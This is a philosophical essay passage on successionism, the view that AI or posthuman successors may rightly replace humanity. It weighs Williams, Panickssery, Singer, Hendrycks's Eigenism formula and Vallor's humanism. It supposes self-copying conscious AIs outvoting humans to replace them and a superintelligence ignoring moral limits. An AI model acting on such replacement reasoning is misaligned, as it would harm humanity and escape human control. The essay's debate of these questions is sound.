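The defence depends on its theology. Williams observed that traditional Christianity makes humans matter absolutely, because God is concerned with them. Even Martin Luther, who thought people wretched and helpless, never doubted that their wretchedness was of the highest importance. If God does care about humans in this way, successionism is a mistake. Someone who doesn't believe in God can share the conclusion about the man with dementia, but needs another argument for it.

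The encyclical's standard is very old, but it is a belief about what people are, not a belief that they once lived better. Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after his predecessor Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*. *Rerum Novarum* responded to the misery of industrial workers by calling for fair wages and workers' associations, without asking for factories to close or workers to return to farming.

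### Preferring one's own

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes much more to the successionists. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could satisfy. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference that she thinks biology has given her. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. (She also thinks that the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, so someone can reject successionism without being an AI doomer.)

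Panickssery allows a lot of change. She does not object to our ape ancestors gradually turning into humans, since each generation came from the one before. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Both end with better animals in charge, but in the second the chimpanzees leave no descendants.

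She might even accept uploading her family to a computer and running their future evolution at enormous speed. The simulation would have to be free of bugs, and every generation in it would have to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves, not as a means of producing grandchildren. She is less sure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could consider and approve each step. Her preference is based on descent and doesn't require a fixed human essence, so she might welcome a very strange posthuman descended from her but turn down a kind, conscious AI that wasn't.

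Her readers questioned what she meant by "kind". One asked whether it meant DNA, a shared culture or just an unbroken chain of free choices, and whether a grandchild could adopt a friendly alien. Another, who sided with her, said his own kind were the people he loved, those who loved him, and those who shared a certain morality. A conscious AI might one day fit that definition.

Her condition that people approve each step is also harder to apply than it looks. One reader recalled that in 2010 he had spent months fighting changes in himself that would have horrified him, and that by 2025 he fully endorsed them. If approval afterwards is enough, almost any change could qualify, especially one made by an AI that was good at changing minds. But requiring approval beforehand would have ruled out the changes this reader now endorses.

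Being hardwired does not justify the preference for humanity either. Another reader said he had a hardwired wish to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Biology explains why people favour their own, but they still have to decide whether that preference is worth keeping.

### The comparison with racism

A racist might say that he too is only favouring his own kind, and that his race is a sort of extended family. Panickssery's analogy doesn't rule out this defence, because most humans are strangers and have no more of a relationship than two members of the same race do.

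Williams takes up the comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He points out that racists and sexists, once they had to justify themselves, seldom thought it enough to say that someone was black or a woman. They claimed, falsely, that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans don't usually offer any such further reason. Rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building go in without first asking whether those inside can reason or use language. Williams accepts that this difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent, since a critic could call it a prejudice so deep that nobody can even think of an excuse for it.

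Williams therefore asks what the critic would put in its place. Peter Singer, the best-known opponent of speciesism, suggests properties such as self-awareness and rationality. If these matter because people value them, people value human beings too. If it is simply better that the universe should contain self-aware creatures, Williams asks from whose point of view it is better. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans are important to humans, and he sees no need for them to be important to anything else.

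This view does not depend on there being a human essence. It ranks humans first only from a human point of view, much as a woman's own children come first for her. It also undercuts the arguments of Sutton and Verdon, who recommend succession as the next stage of the universe or as its will. Samuel gives successionists the same reply, that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves.

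*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on Williams's essay, objects that a person can think animals matter as much as humans without appealing to the universe's point of view, because this too is a judgement humans make from a human point of view. It also asks why loyalty to a group should ever be exempt from justification, when some loyalties are admirable and others are vile. The first objection has a consequence for AI.

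Sutton and Faggella are human, so their wish for a successor is also a human point of view. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but admits that he has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Grau can only point out that this person's values have no firmer foundation than his own. Williams undermines the successionists' claim to speak for the universe, which leaves a disagreement among humans.

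The ethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species is too arbitrary to matter, because it depends on who can breed with whom. He imagines people discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon, and expects nobody would care much. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, so neighbours who turned out to be silicon would still count as human. This is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his view less of a barrier to AI than it first appears. If silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, an AI that grew up among people and shared their lives might come to be human in that sense too. Williams's view would also permit any enhancement after which people still recognised one another as human, though it sets no exact limit.

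### Siding with the visitors

To test his view, Williams imagines visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are. After studying us, they conclude that the universe would be better off without humans, or at least without human prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, which they can remove painlessly. Williams suspects that people who reject the human prejudice would have to help them. He would resist out of loyalty to his species, which he compares to a people defending its culture against another that wants to absorb it.

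Singer accepts the challenge. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would decide to remove our species, but if one did, he thinks the courageous answer would be "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau points out that this allows them to fight back but doesn't show that they would be right to.

Singer's answer is consistent, and whether it is courageous or absurd depends on what a reader was surer of to begin with. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three books, describes the same choice. Some ethical principles seem to imply that humans should come far below insects and AIs. Even if the argument is valid, a reader can either accept its conclusion as a moral discovery, much as astronomers accepted that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, or take it as proof that the principles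 are wrong.

The example of the visitors does help with the comparison to racism, because it shows that it matters who is under threat. Hardly anyone would call a small nation racist for favouring its own by refusing to be absorbed by a powerful neighbour, but favouring its own would not excuse it for enslaving a minority at home. Successionists ask humans to give up their place, so humans are in the small nation's position, and partiality is a respectable reason to refuse. But if some AIs are already conscious, and companies own, copy and delete them, then humans are the powerful party, and "they are not our kind" is a very poor reason to ignore the AIs' interests.

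Williams never suggested that loyalty to humans excuses cruelty to other creatures. But he thought that animals "will never come of age" because they cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A conscious AI could ask for a justification, and it might not accept the answer that humans matter more to humans.

### When AIs prefer their own

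Panickssery says it would be odd for her to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects everyone to agree on a general right to prefer one's own. An AI could also claim that right for AIs, and its makers could claim it on behalf of a machine they thought of as their child. The critic who defended "territoriality" against Faggella faced the same difficulty.

Partiality toward family has limits. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not gamble with the lives of the children next door. Likewise, affection for an AI doesn't entitle anyone to risk everyone else's future. A superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore these limits, so partiality is most useful as a reason not to create such a rival.

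Panickssery's readers disagreed about whether that would be unfair to the AIs. One argued that it could not be, because beings who never exist have no wish to exist. Another replied that he was very glad to exist, and that similar beings would be glad too if someone created them. Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on the second reader's view, while his 2026 paper leaves out beings who might never exist. But anyone who regrets every happy being that might have existed has an endless number to regret, including humans, so this complaint does not apply only to AIs.

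A further reader proposed splitting the universe. "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, would get everything within a billion light years. "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who doesn't mind what minds are made of, would get the rest, out to 45 billion. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so Mandy's share would be

1 / 45³ ≈ 1 / 91,000.

Even this tiny fraction is far more than Mandy could use, which suggests the conflict is not really about space. Someone else objected that she doesn't want to risk everything she has for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. She would also have to trust his successors to keep the agreement for billions of years.

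Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to make use of AIs' partiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that anyone, human or AI, should value the wellbeing of others in proportion to how much of their own "pattern" those others carry, meaning their memories, relationships, projects and values. The total to maximise is

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*,

where *w* is a being's wellbeing and *c* is its connectedness, the share of the pattern that it carries. If *c* is 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else, this is egoism. If *c* is 1 for everyone, it is utilitarianism. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent may save her own child before two strangers but the strangers still count.

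A community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, history and mutual trust. When several beings carry the same piece of it, they divide the credit, so making more copies adds nothing. Suppose that humans now carry the whole pattern between them, with an average wellbeing of *h*, and that AI successors would carry only a fraction *f* of it, with an average wellbeing of *a*. However many AIs there were, their connectedness would add up to *f*. Replacing humans would be an improvement only if

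*f* × *a* > *h*, which is the same as *a* > *h* / *f*.

If *f* is 1 per cent, the AIs would have to be more than a hundred times as happy as humans. Hendrycks can thus reject a future in which a hundred trillion barely contented AIs replace a billion joyful people. A utilitarian who only adds up happiness would have to prefer that future.

The formula makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks imagines a computer that experiences bliss thousands of times more intense than any human can. He says a mayor should not sell the city's parks to build it, because it has no connection to the city. But an AI that had learned from human writing would presumably have some connection to humanity. If that connection were 1 per cent, bliss a thousand times as great as ours would outweigh our own. Someone who finds that result unacceptable has to appeal to something that no amount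 of happiness can outweigh, such as a person's right not to be killed.

Hendrycks suggests giving AIs long, private histories with particular people, so that an AI would lose part of itself if those people died. He thinks this would be safer than a single model that serves hundreds of millions of users and is close to none of them. His proposal offers a conscious AI a real place in society, which Panickssery's argument does not. But an AI devoted to one person has reason to favour that person over everyone else, as a good friend might, and this would be alarming in a superintelligence that belonged to a dictator.

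### A humanism without a blueprint

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants to repair humanism instead of replacing it with loyalty. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she tells Sigal Samuel that earlier humanists were wrong to think that other living things lack feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She understands why people who have corrected that error might think they should next stop favouring humans altogether. But she regards contempt for humanity as a symptom of a lonely, exhausted society with decayed institutions, not a more enlightened way of thinking.

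That may explain why some people are drawn to transhumanism, though not Yudkowsky. Vallor's more important point is that someone can be for humanity without being against technology.

Samuel agrees with the successionists that humans will not look the same in a thousand or a million years. It bothered her that classical humanism offers no good way to decide which changes to accept, and she has sketched a version that might. It favours changes that keep many ways of living possible, made in small steps that people choose democratically, and it does not prescribe what a human must be. By this standard, an anti-ageing drug that anyone could take or refuse would easily be acceptable, but launching a superintelligence that settled the future all at once would not, even if it were benevolent.

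Samuel's approach has an advantage over Panickssery's for people who don't want enhancement. One of Panickssery's readers thought most people might eventually see having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. On Samuel's principles, the majority would have a reason to leave such parents alone, because forbidding them to have unenhanced children would close off a way of living that billions of people have found worthwhile.

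Some ways of living cannot coexist, however. In the same discussion, a reader mentioned people who want to abolish wild ecosystems to end animal suffering, and others who want to protect them. Giving each side half the planet would satisfy neither, since both care about what happens in the other half. Small steps can also add up to a result that nobody voted for, as when each generation has a few more enhanced children than the last.

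Conscious AIs raise a harder problem for Samuel and Vallor, because a democracy has to decide who can vote. An AI that copied itself once a month, and whose copies did the same, would outnumber the present human population after 33 months. If every copy had a vote, the AIs could then vote to replace humanity. But refusing conscious AIs any say would repeat the exceptionalism that Vallor criticises. People might avoid both results by agreeing on limits to copying before giving any AI a vote, which is a good reason to take that step slowly.

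### Ten fingers and ten toes

Some defenders of humanity make the present human form their standard. One of Panickssery's readers quotes the American writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who wants "humans forever", with "their ten fingers and ten toes", and calls us "the best it's going to get". Hoel accepts technology, since he imagines humans colonising the galaxy and babies looking out of the portholes of space stations. But he gives no reason in this passage why the best possible body should happen to be the one people have now, and his choice of standard resembles Heidegger's choice of the windmill.

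Panickssery comes close to this when she calls biology and evolution a reliable process of improvement and reflection, and thinks that looking for a faster one is too risky. Evolution doesn't reflect, and for most of history it worked partly through the deaths of half of all children before they grew up. People may still be wise to avoid the risk, but the old process was always harsher than she makes it sound.

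Her main argument doesn't depend on that claim. A mother who refuses to exchange her daughter for a better child isn't longing for the past. The daughter is alive now, and most of what the mother wants to protect is still in the future.
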